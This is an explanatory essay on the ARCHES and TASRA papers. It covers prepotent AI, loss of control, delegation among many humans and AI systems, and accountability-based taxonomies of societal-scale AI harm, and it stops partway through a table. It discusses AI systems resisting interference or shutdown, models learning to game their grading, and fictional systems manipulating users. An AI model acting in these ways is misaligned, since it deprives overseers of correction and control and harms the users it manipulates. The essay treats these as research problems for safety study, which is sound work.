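# ARCHES and TASRA: two classifications of AI risk beyond a single misaligned system

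## What is prepotent AI, and why is it defined apart from superintelligence?

The usual argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe concerns one very capable system whose goals differ from those of its makers. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the system gathers power until people can no longer take it back. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) states the argument carefully, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists its steps. According to the argument, some AI systems will be highly capable, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and know that they are AI systems. Some of these will be misaligned and will seek power to achieve their goals. Humanity will permanently lose its power, and this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

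Two papers consider AI risks beyond those from a single misaligned system. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, wrote the first with David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) examines how AI could lead to human extinction and describes 29 directions of technical research that might make this less likely. It does not try to show that extinction is likely. Critch wrote the second, shorter paper with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the same center. *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (2023) classifies harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. Critch and Russell say that most research papers on risks of this scale had dealt with a single misaligned system, which leaves out the harm that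 many systems can do by interacting, or that people can do by misusing a system that works as intended.

Critch and Krueger describe alignment as the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of someone else, who may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Their own subject is "existential safety", meaning the prevention of human extinction. Critch explained why they didn't just call it "AI safety" in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, which the October 2020 essay *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length. He said that researchers who feared extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism at a time when it was hard to discuss bad outcomes at all. By 2020 he was hearing people say that navigation in self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which makes little sense if the words are taken literally.

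Extinction is also narrower than what many philosophers mean by existential risk. Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of humanity's potential. Critch and Krueger leave those out because people can agree on what extinction is but would argue for a long time about which other futures are as bad. On the podcast, Critch proposed calling the other risks "societal-scale risks", a phrase later used in TASRA's title.

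In 2020 Critch and Krueger judged the AI systems then in use too limited to threaten humanity, but they expected some work on present-day safety, fairness and accountability to carry over to systems that could. Their judgment about the systems in use is now dated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors and Russell on its steering committee, treats AI behavior that undermines human control as both a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning. The evidence so far concerns component capabilities, not a full loss of control.

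### Two clauses and three capabilities

"Prepotent" is a rare English adjective for something very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger apply it to an AI system or technology whose deployment would meet two conditions:

- The resulting changes to the Earth would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to it so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse those changes. Merely altering their course does not count as stopping them.

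The second clause means that the group could not stop the change even if every member suddenly agreed that it must stop. A technology that people could shut down, but never agree to shut down, is therefore not prepotent, however much damage it does.

Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible in principle, since evolution gives no reason to think humans are the upper limit on controlling an environment. They name three capabilities, any of which might be enough to make a system prepotent. A system with *technological autonomy* outperforms the world's best scientists and engineers combined at new research. It could build a prepotent system, or become one by expanding its own activities, and people would be as helpless against the expansion as other animals are against human industry. *Replication speed* is a system's capacity to copy itself and use up physical resources before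 civilization can intervene. *Social acumen* is the capacity to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to one man's influence through language, as evidence that words can do harm on a vast scale.

The argument that replication speed could make an AI unstoppable rests on an analogy with a virus. A virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It breaks down cells for material to make more virus, and the host dies as a side effect. The virus only has to overcome the immune system, which is one narrow problem. This example separates prepotence from superintelligence more clearly than the other two capabilities do, because it shows that something can be unstoppable without understanding anything. A system that outperforms all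 the world's top researchers combined is already superhuman across much of what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The funder Open Philanthropy had already introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That is close to the first clause of the definition of prepotent AI, so prepotent AI is roughly transformative AI that nobody can stop. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) instead made "practically irreversible" change the core of "transformative", which brings the two ideas closer. I think they still differ, because a change like electricity can be irreversible in practice just because hardly anyone wants to undo it, whereas prepotent AI can't be stopped even by people who want to stop it.

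Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Critch and Krueger do not start from this concept, partly because a system could endanger humanity with only some of those abilities. They also worry about the argument that leads from superintelligence to danger. Bostrom holds that a superintelligent system would probably be unstoppable, and he relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference. The thesis applies to systems that approximate rational agents, with goals and plans for reaching them. If the case for concern depends on rational agency, it does not cover a virus, which has no goals or plans, or a group of trading programs with no common goal.

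Presenting Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* on his website, Critch called prepotence "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). The 2020 announcement of the report by CHAI, the Berkeley center, added that prepotence is likely to arrive first. If every superintelligent system is prepotent, prepotence cannot arrive later than superintelligence. Bostrom's argument about rational agents was supposed to establish that premise, but Critch and Krueger chose not to rely on it. The October 2020 essay instead questions whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is even a meaningful idea.

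### What people can still do

Critch and Krueger's third category is a subset of the other two. It consists of AI whose deployment creates conditions the human species cannot survive. They call this category unsurvivable AI or, more often, misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI).

| After the deployment of | humanity |
|---|---|
| transformative AI | faces a huge change, but may be able to stop or reverse it |
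| prepotent AI | cannot stop or reverse the change, but may be able to steer it |
| misaligned prepotent AI | can no longer prevent its own extinction |

A system counts as "deployed" in a category whether it belonged to that category when people released it or entered it later. Every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, so the three deployment times must come in order, T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI), though they may coincide. A system can become an MPAI without changing. If a war destroyed enough of humanity's resources, people might be unable to survive a system that they could have survived before the war.

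ARCHES uses "misaligned" more narrowly than usual. A system that ignores everyone's wishes would ordinarily count as misaligned, but in ARCHES a prepotent system doesn't if it leaves the human species alive, however miserable. A LessWrong post, *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, called this boundary clear but "maybe overly restrictive", and Critch and Krueger allow that other contexts may call for another threshold. They also mention, but set aside, "extinctive" AI, a prepotent technology under which people could avoid extinction at every point but never do. Setting it aside seems to me a real loss, because one of their main fears about a world with many AI systems and many owners is that people will fail to act together while there is still time.

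Critch and Krueger define "misaligned" narrowly but "AI system" broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. A whole economy of automated companies can therefore count as one misaligned prepotent system, even if no company in it plans to harm anyone. This breadth makes the definition somewhat vague about causes. For example, if one system builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, Critch and Krueger leave open whether the first system brought that about.

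### The human fragility argument

None of this shows that a prepotent system would be deadly. For that Critch and Krueger offer what they call the human fragility argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans survive only within narrow physical limits. They need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and the right temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars.
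2. A prepotent system, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale, and nobody can stop it.
3. Many kinds of change, if they compound over time, will breach at least one of the limits. Any particular route to that result is unlikely, but it is much more likely that *some* route will lead there.
4. So a prepotent system, absent any effort to make it safe, will probably produce a world in which humans cannot live.

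ARCHES adds that coordinated effort would lower the risk, but that it is hard to tell by how much without a rigorous theory of global safety.

To illustrate the third step with made-up numbers, suppose there are twenty limits and a 5% chance of breaching each, independently of the others. The chance of breaching at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But that figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Designers who remember oxygen will probably remember water too, and a system that checks whether people are still alive protects all twenty limits at once. If the breaches always happen together or not at all, the chance of breaching at least one is only 5%.

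The second step is also weaker than it looks. A prepotent system must transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity has survived its own transformation so far, so the size of a change alone does not make it deadly. The change must also continue in a harmful direction, and people must be unable to redirect it. Yet Critch and Krueger say that people may still be able to steer a prepotent system's impact.

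Critch and Krueger write that an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable for humans, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. Developers don't generate AI systems arbitrarily, however. They train and select them to be useful to human customers. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this and say that whether humans could survive a prepotent AI depends on the distribution from which the system comes, which in turn depends on how much coordinated safety effort humanity makes. They leave open whether a given effort would be enough. They cite Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which implies that catastrophic failures are to be expected in tightly coupled complex systems, but also research on organizations that have run hazardous systems for decades without incident.

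Rohin Shah addressed the same point in the Alignment Newsletter in June 2020. Shah argued that a generally intelligent AI could easily keep humans around if it wanted to, much as people could easily preserve the habitats of deer. It would already have the knowledge of what humans need, so the important question is which systems we should expect to get. If developers build AI that tries to do what humanity wants, "we're probably fine". If there are many systems, each doing what its own users want, and those users conflict, the combined result looks more random and extinction becomes a more likely default.

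I find Shah's objection persuasive for intelligent systems, where it makes the argument depend on conflict among the people AI serves rather than on human biology. It does not cover something like the virus, which has no wants and no knowledge of its host's needs, and Critch and Krueger defined prepotence broadly enough to include such things. What remains of the fragility argument is that anyone who wants to deploy an unstoppable technology should have to show why people would survive it. Critch said more bluntly on the podcast that we should not make prepotent AI at all, and ARCHES likewise suggests building beneficial AI that people can still stop.

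### What became of the word

The October 2020 essay enthusiastically adopted the terms "prepotence" and "existential safety", and its author admitted to having assumed until then that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe. However, "prepotence" does not seem to have caught on outside discussions of ARCHES, and Critch and Russell introduce their own classification without it. The idea that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent did circulate in other terms. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources.

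Official documents now use the term "loss of control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". "Impossible" is close to the second clause of prepotence, and "one or more" allows for many systems. Unlike the first clause of prepotence, the definition does not require a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition and notes that a permanent loss of control will not always lead to extinction, which is the same distinction as that between prepotent AI and MPAI.

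The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control more loosely, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). This definition covers a single model, and the loss need not be permanent, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They compared many definitions, found no consensus, and proposed three degrees of severity. Only the highest, "strict" loss of control, which they illustrate with human extinction, resembles MPAI.

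Authors also disagree about whether loss of control requires an AI that is trying to take control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases in which people passively cede control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) consider only power-seeking systems and exclude cases in which competition pushes people to hand over decisions until oversight becomes impractical. They reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The grade therefore applies to the single power-seeking agent of the usual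 argument and does not cover an economy of automated companies.

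## Why might aligning each AI with its user not be enough?

An economy of automated companies could go badly wrong even if every system in it did what its owner asked. "Alignment" is an awkward word for that problem. It is fairly clear what it means for one AI system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear what it means for a system to be aligned with ten people who disagree. A group of systems might count as aligned when each serves its own user, or only when their combined effect is good. Critch and Krueger therefore organize their research agenda around delegation, in which humans who want something done hand responsibility for it to AI systems. They distinguish four kinds and always count the humans first:

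- *Single/single*: one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system, as when a person uses an assistant.
- *Single/multi*: one stakeholder delegates to several systems, as when a company runs a fleet of warehouse robots.
- *Multi/single*: several stakeholders delegate to one system, as when a group of governments shares a system for monitoring the environment.
- *Multi/multi*: several stakeholders delegate to several systems, as on a road where self-driving cars from rival makers carry different passengers.

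An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell when an institution is this united. The number of systems also depends partly on viewpoint, since the same machines can count as several interacting systems for one purpose and as a single composite system for another.

In all four kinds of delegation, people need three capacities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey what it should do, whether through code, training data or typed requests. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when the other two have failed, for example by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Critch and Krueger count unplugging a machine as control rather than instruction because it overrides all other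 instructions. In their comparison, a manager needs some idea of what an employee can do, a way to explain the job, and the power to revoke the employee's building pass.

Methods that preserve these capacities with one system can fail with many. A shutdown procedure that is safe for each machine alone may be dangerous when all of them shut down at once, just as a hospital can manage without one doctor but not without all of them. Shutting down only some of the machines can be even worse, because those still running may depend on the ones that stopped. A pilot can normally take off safely, for example, but not if the air traffic controllers have just stopped work. Having more stakeholders also creates other difficulties, such as how one company can inspect a rival's system without invading the rival's privacy.

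### How one user and one system become many

These complications could wait if powerful AI stayed under one user's control, but Critch and Krueger think it won't. According to their "multiplicity thesis", soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for more people to share control of it and for its makers or others to replicate it.

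The number of people can grow in two ways. Outsiders will want to own or share a system that can have so much impact. The creators may also disagree about how to use it, particularly if they never settled the question beforehand because they doubted the system would work. The number of systems can grow because the creators can profit by selling copies, or because other research groups see what the system can do and reproduce its abilities.

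None of this requires anyone to behave badly, but it does assume that whoever builds the first powerful system doesn't use it to stop others from being built. Some people have proposed doing that as a solution. Critch rejected the idea on the Future of Life Institute podcast, according to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, because many people would oppose such a concentration of power and because relying on one group creates a single point of failure.

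### The case for preparing early

Society might cope with many users and many AI systems without special technical preparation. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which people would coordinate by ordinary political means once powerful single/single systems existed. For example, governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which bans the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The Internet Engineering Task Force has no formal hierarchy, but it has created and governed the internet's basic protocols by rough consensus.

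For the pessimistic view, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, which arose from competing trading programs, and the First World War, in which generals had not yet learned to fight with machine guns and mustard gas. They also offer a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster than they can today. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously. But if the industries that sped up most were polluting ones, they could quickly ruin the environment, and the upheaval might tempt people to seize power by destructive means or by war. Powerful AI that serves individual users well could destabilize the world in a similar way.

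At a thousand times normal speed, 14 years of thinking takes about five days. Speed could also help, because accelerated diplomats could negotiate something like the Montreal Protocol within a week. The danger in the thought experiment arises when harmful activities speed up and the activities that restrain them do not. The example therefore gives more reason to worry about who gets powerful AI and for what purpose than about speed itself.

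Critch and Krueger do not predict which view will prove right. They conclude with the value judgment that it is wise to work out the technical challenges of multi/multi delegation, and possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. They add that pessimism is most useful when it prevents what it predicts. Their argument supports doing some of this research early, but not preferring it to research on aligning single systems.

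### How helpful research can do harm

A stronger claim is that solving alignment for one user and one system could create a multi/multi world before anyone understands it. Suppose researchers find a way for one person to direct one powerful system reliably, and companies build products on the discovery and sell them to many customers. The customers' systems then begin to affect one another in ways nobody has accounted for, because the research covered only one user and one system.

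Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Knowledge about single/single delegation helps researchers understand the harder cases, but products based on that knowledge can bring those cases about too soon. Societies usually learn from releasing a technology too early, but they couldn't if the mistake caused human extinction.

Single/single solutions could also do harm by making competing developers more willing to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back, or by creating false confidence if the solutions work only on weaker systems. For example, "just turn it off" is good advice for a simple machine, but no government could safely follow it if its country's food distribution depended on the machine.

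The argument does not show that alignment research is harmful on balance. Without it, companies might sell just as many systems and know less about how to direct them. The net effect depends on whether better alignment mainly improves the systems that companies release or mainly leads companies to release them sooner. Critch later had to defend his answer to that question.

### The 29 research directions

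Critch and Krueger arrange their 29 directions by the kind of delegation involved and the capacity each would improve. The table gives each direction's number.

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 1–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 |
| Single/multi | 13–16 | 17–20 | none |
| Multi/single | 21 | 22–24 | 25 |
| Multi/multi | 26 | 27 | 28–29 |

According to ARCHES, discoveries in one part of its table of research directions should help with work further down and to the right. Twenty of the directions involve a single human stakeholder, and only four concern many people with many systems, the case that most worries Critch. For the control of many systems by one person, ARCHES describes problems but proposes no direction, leaving that to future researchers.

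Some of the research directions conflict with each other. Direction 21 would let a committee discuss an AI system in private, so that a member who wants to shut it down can say so without the system finding out and making shutdown harder. Direction 22 would have the system model the committee's deliberations, so that it can fill in details the committee left out of its instructions. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that these aims are nearly opposite and suggest that reconciling them may be an important problem in itself. They also discuss how each direction could backfire.

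**Shareable execution control (direction 25).** Giving each of several parties control over part of a system's operation can help keep them all content with it. In an example from Critch and Krueger, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for the same control over Beta's use. This shared control gives them less reason to race.

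The simplest form of shared control is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. A more general approach is secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs. Parties who don't trust software alone could each hold a physically separate part of the trained system. Some existing methods, such as federated learning, spread a system's training over many participants but don't give any one of them the power to stop it.

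It is hard to decide who should be able to stop a shared AI system. If every party can stop it, a few nervous ones may do so too often for the system to be worth sharing. If stopping it takes unanimous agreement, one reckless party can keep it running. Once a society depends on the system, anyone who can switch it off can also threaten to do so. Critch and Krueger would give such powers only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make the powers revocable. They also see the problem as an argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

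**Capacity oversight criteria (direction 26).** American farms become subject to rules once they pass a certain size, measured for instance by production or fuel storage. Critch and Krueger want similar thresholds for AI developers, based on the data, bandwidth and computing power that might be enough to build prepotent AI, meaning AI that transforms the world and that nobody can stop. The thresholds would divide work into four kinds: work that is obviously safe, work that calls for the developer's own precautions, work that needs outside oversight, and work that no one should do.

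Researchers can't safely find the thresholds by building prepotent systems, so they could begin with games, measuring how much extra memory or processing speed one program needs to dominate another, or to learn faster than its opponent can adapt. They would then look for a theory that lets them predict dominance without running the games. These experiments are themselves risky because they select for systems that are good at dominating others. Malicious groups could also use published thresholds to learn what to acquire, and many developers would probably stay just under the limit, as drivers do with speed limits.

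The direction is also limited for multi/multi delegation, because a threshold applied to each research group separately does not catch systems that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The direction would help outsiders learn what a developer is building, but someone would still have to study how the products interact.

**Human-compatible equilibria (direction 29).** Critch and Krueger introduce the last direction in ARCHES with the story of Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire firms that specialize in getting blogs ranked highly in search results. Alice hires one too, at first only for the layout. When she falls behind again, she lets the firm write the headlines, and eventually it writes every post in her name. Each step serves her wishes at the time, but by the end she has no role in her own blog. The story illustrates how people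 can be displaced by systems that do what they ask.

People might lose economic and social roles because they are slower than software, make worse decisions, or have minds that nobody can inspect the way they can inspect a program. The research question is which roles would give no one a reason to replace the human.

To make the question precise, Critch and Krueger use the idea of a program equilibrium. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs then play a game on their behalf. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, on seeing the other's program, would want to replace their own. A person is not a program, so the definition needs a stand-in. A human-compatible equilibrium is a triple (*H*, *P*, *Q*), where *H* is a human, *P* is a program that models the human, and *Q* is an AI system. It must meet two conditions:

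1. *P* and *Q* are in a program equilibrium.
2. The way *P* plays against *Q* is an excellent predictor of how *H* plays against *Q*.

Readability matters because programs that can inspect each other can reach agreements that people can't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *C* has a proof, both programs can find it and will cooperate, so *C* is true. This implication can itself be proved from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if *C* is provable, then *C*" also proves *C*. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. In 2019, Critch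 showed that a generalized form of the theorem works for programs that might otherwise get stuck reasoning about each other's reasoning.

A person has no source code to show, so they might be shut out of an economy in which machines trust one another because of proofs about their source code. A good enough model of the person could stand in for the code, but the assurance would depend on the model's quality and everyone's willingness to rely on it. The definition also guarantees only that nobody wants to replace the human, who could still be badly off. The same research could help populations of AI systems settle into stable arrangements that exclude people.

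### Will companies solve single/single alignment anyway?

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, Critch said existential risk would most likely come from externalities, meaning harms to people outside a transaction, produced by many competing AI systems and stakeholders. He argued that companies have strong incentives to make a system do what its user wants, even in unfamiliar conditions, so research on that will get funded, but that nobody has the same incentive to prevent harm from interactions among systems and stakeholders. The Alignment Newsletter illustrates his point with a patient who receives a huge medical bill because an authorization form is missing. The patient or the doctor's office could have prevented this, but doing so was not clearly anyone's job. Critch therefore advised researchers with no strong preference to choose delegation with many stakeholders over transparency,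 because he expected transparency to become profitable soon. He also advised them to choose transparency over robustness.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) extended the argument to established fields, drawing on views he had formed mostly while writing ARCHES. He wrote that contributions to alignment were "generally unhelpful to existential safety". He rated preference learning and robustness to unfamiliar conditions 1 out of 10 for their help with existential safety. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, and 8 to interpretability and accountability.

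In the comments, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, challenged the assumption behind Critch's lowest scores. Critch supposed that companies release a product when its reliability reaches a fixed level, so better research brings the release date forward without making the released product more reliable. Christiano suggested that companies might weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its points for reliability and speed add up to ten, and would have released one with four for reliability and six for speed. If research adds two points of reliability, the product needs only four for speed, so customers get something slower but more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates real decisions so heavily that one can treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data on how companies decide.

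Christiano also asked why aligned AI would not help with multi/multi problems, since firms and governments could use it and systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He favored improving institutions directly and making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society. The second approach is also the natural remedy for the uneven acceleration in the thought experiment. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's power does not automatically make a society healthier and may hasten its destruction. He thought an AI system must also fit into society, meaning that people other than its user can see what it does and that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he thought, they will fight over it. This is a good reason to want more from an AI system than alignment with its user, but it does not show that technical research is the best way to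 get it.

Rohin Shah took a middle position in the Alignment Newsletter. Assuming no extra effort from people motivated by the long-term future, Shah estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment, meaning AI that does not try to do what its users want. Shah was inclined to give the risks from interaction a similar weight. Critch thought them far more likely to cause extinction, but Shah expected governments, regulators and national security agencies to address many of them, as such institutions had solved similar problems before without much technical research. Shah thought work on interaction was perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected among people already concerned with these risks, but intent alignment looked easier to make progress on. Shah was quite unsure which to recommend to someone with technical skills.

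A commenter writing "as an author" of ARCHES, presumably Krueger, the only author besides Critch, disagreed with Critch by name. The commenter denied that economic incentives would solve single/single alignment well enough or soon enough. Shah answered that this possibility was exactly where the 10% came from. They also disagreed about institutions. The commenter cited climate change, which Shah accepted as evidence against the optimistic view, though weaker evidence than the commenter believed. Shah's counterexamples were roads, clean water, literacy and the absence of nuclear war. When the commenter raised a more extreme version of the thought experiment, in which everyone wakes up tomorrow a million times smarter, Shah roughly agreed that it would end badly but did not expect such a sudden change.

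By 2026 the evidence on incentives favored Critch's co-author. AI companies pay for alignment research, as Critch expected, but that research has not solved the problem, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus still lists behavior that undermines human control among the practical problems of safety testing. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) that Christiano had warned at that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

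Christiano's warning is a forecast, but it identifies a weakness in the argument from incentives. A company loses customers when its product visibly fails, but it loses far fewer when the product only appears to succeed, because neither the customers nor the company's tests detect the failure. Commercial pressure therefore does the least to prevent the failures that are hardest to detect, and these become more dangerous as systems become more capable. This undermines the division of labor that Critch proposed, in which companies would take care of single/single alignment and leave concerned researchers free to work on the rest. The case for studying interaction still holds, because aligned systems could still harm people collectively.

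## How do the two papers classify the ways AI could do catastrophic harm?

Both papers classify the ways AI could do catastrophic harm with a series of yes/no questions about the people who made the technology. The possibilities include aligned systems that harm people collectively, a developer who misjudges a system, a company that doesn't care what damage its product does, and a government that wants the damage. Critch and Russell base their version on fault tree analysis, a method safety engineers use to make sure they have considered every possible failure. The earliest work they cite on it is a 1961 Bell Labs study of launch control.

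A fault tree starts from an event engineers want to prevent, such as an accidental missile launch. Each branch tests a condition, often whether some part of the system is working. If the branches at every fork cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints. The branches of a yes/no question always do this if the question has a definite answer.

A classification can cover every harm without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which wouldn't help anyone prevent them. They say a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They chose to sort by accountability because knowing who caused a harm, and whether they meant to, suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

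Their tree starts from AI causing harm on the scale of a society. Someone using it goes through five questions in order and stops at the first "no":

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a unified group, such as a company, military or social movement, that is primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
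| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

If all five answers are yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization.

The question about a unified group has to come first, because the other four concern what "the creators" expect and want, and may have no answer if there is no such group. A 2015 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes dangers that arise on purpose, by mistake or from a system's environment, either before or after deployment. Critch and Russell call it useful but not exhaustive, because it presumes that a system's creators share one intention. When different people build several systems for different purposes, there may be no shared intention, and Type 1 covers those cases.

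### Harms that the creators did not foresee

Type 2 covers technology that affects society far more than its creators expected. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, developers make a chatbot that people can talk to about stress. In a six-month trial, users say it helps them a great deal, and almost none regret using it. The developers then release a free version that works offline, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. The trial did not recruit groups of friends, but after the release, friends receive the same advice at the same time and leave their jobs or drop out of college together.

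Critch and Russell want professional standards that encourage developers to anticipate such effects, and AI systems that limit their own impact. A system could predict its impact from an internal model of the world, or learn to control it from a signal supplied by a trusted outside source. They also propose "scope sensitivity", meaning that a system should usually act more cautiously when more copies of it are running. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park. Each copy would need to know roughly how many others exist, which requires at least some communication. This remedy would be hard to apply to the chatbot in Critch and Russell's own story, which works without an internet connection.

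Type 3 covers technology that its creators expected to be important but not dangerous. In the example, an email program suggests replies and privately explains why it suggests them. It learns from whether users send its suggestions. Users send more of them when the explanations make them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might be jealous or offended. Over several years, the program makes much of the population secretive and easily offended. The company didn't want this, but it had measured how much people used the program and not how it affected them.

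Critch and Russell call it "racketeering" when a system creates problems that make its user rely on it more. One simple precaution would have been to ask users how they felt about their email. A more ambitious remedy is an assistance game, in which the AI system aims to serve a person's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and must learn them from the person's behavior. Deception is then a poor strategy, because it corrupts the system's evidence about what the person wants.

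An assistance game can still go wrong if its designers specify it badly, and the simplest version does not deal with technology that changes what people want. It also does nothing for the people who receive the emails. To include them, Critch and Russell suggest a game with at least four players (the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society), but they do not work out how to play it.

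### Harms that the creators accept or intend

In Type 4, the creators foresee a substantial risk and go ahead anyway, for a reason such as profit. Critch and Russell imagine a company, X-corp, with an automated system that tries out variations of its product and keeps those that attract more users. Some of the variations it keeps attract users by leading existing users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them brings in an outside auditor. The auditor can't work out what the system is doing, and no law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, so the audit finds no fault.

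The proposed remedy is laws requiring companies to account for how their products affect users' well-being, much as food and drug companies must submit to testing, together with research on AI whose decisions people can understand. The research would not be enough by itself, because X-corp in the story benefits from being hard to audit and has no reason to adopt a more transparent method until someone requires it to.

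Critch and Russell tell no story for Type 5 because they think it is easy to imagine criminals making a delivery drone carry explosives or a therapy program cause trauma. They propose releasing software in a form that resists tampering. Suppose developers want to publish a program that describes pictures but won't describe people, so that nobody can use it to target individuals. Leaving people out of the training data might not work, because the program could generalize and describe them anyway. The developers could instead attach a second program that checks each picture first. They would then scramble the combined code so that it behaves as before but a hacker can't take it apart to remove the check.

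Cryptographers have been developing a theoretical basis for such scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation. In 2023, Critch and Russell judged it too inefficient for practical use. Even an efficient version would protect only the products of careful developers, because criminals who build their own system have no reason to include the check.

The same defenses could stop governments that lack strong AI laboratories of their own. To reduce the risk from more capable states (Type 6), computer scientists can refuse to design lethal autonomous weapons. Critch and Russell also suggest, as "a long shot", building AI that gives states less reason to fight. They propose starting with a video game in which Alice can see the goal but only Bob has the controller. Alice can write Bob a message, which carries a points penalty, or choose one suggested by an AI assistant, which doesn't. If the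 assistant learns to suggest useful messages, researchers could give both players goals of their own and have the assistant propose agreements between them.

A mediator can succeed without being fair. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Bob thinks it is 20%. If they bet $10 at even odds, with Alice betting on rain, each expects to gain $6 on average, but they can't both be right. A mediator could exploit two countries' different beliefs in the same way to get them to agree to a treaty. If it refuses to do so, they may not reach an agreement. Mediation also leaves out much of Type 6, which includes the use of AI in law enforcement, because a government that uses AI to oppress its own citizens is not looking for a compromise with them.

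### The earlier tree in ARCHES

Three years before TASRA, Critch and Krueger built a similar tree in ARCHES for a narrower event, the deployment of misaligned prepotent AI, which nobody can stop and humanity can't survive. Its first question is also whether a single team was responsible. The others are whether the team failed to recognize that the technology would be prepotent, whether the team failed to recognize that it would be misaligned, and whether the team permitted the deployment.

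| Type in ARCHES | Example | Closest type in TASRA |
|---|---|---|
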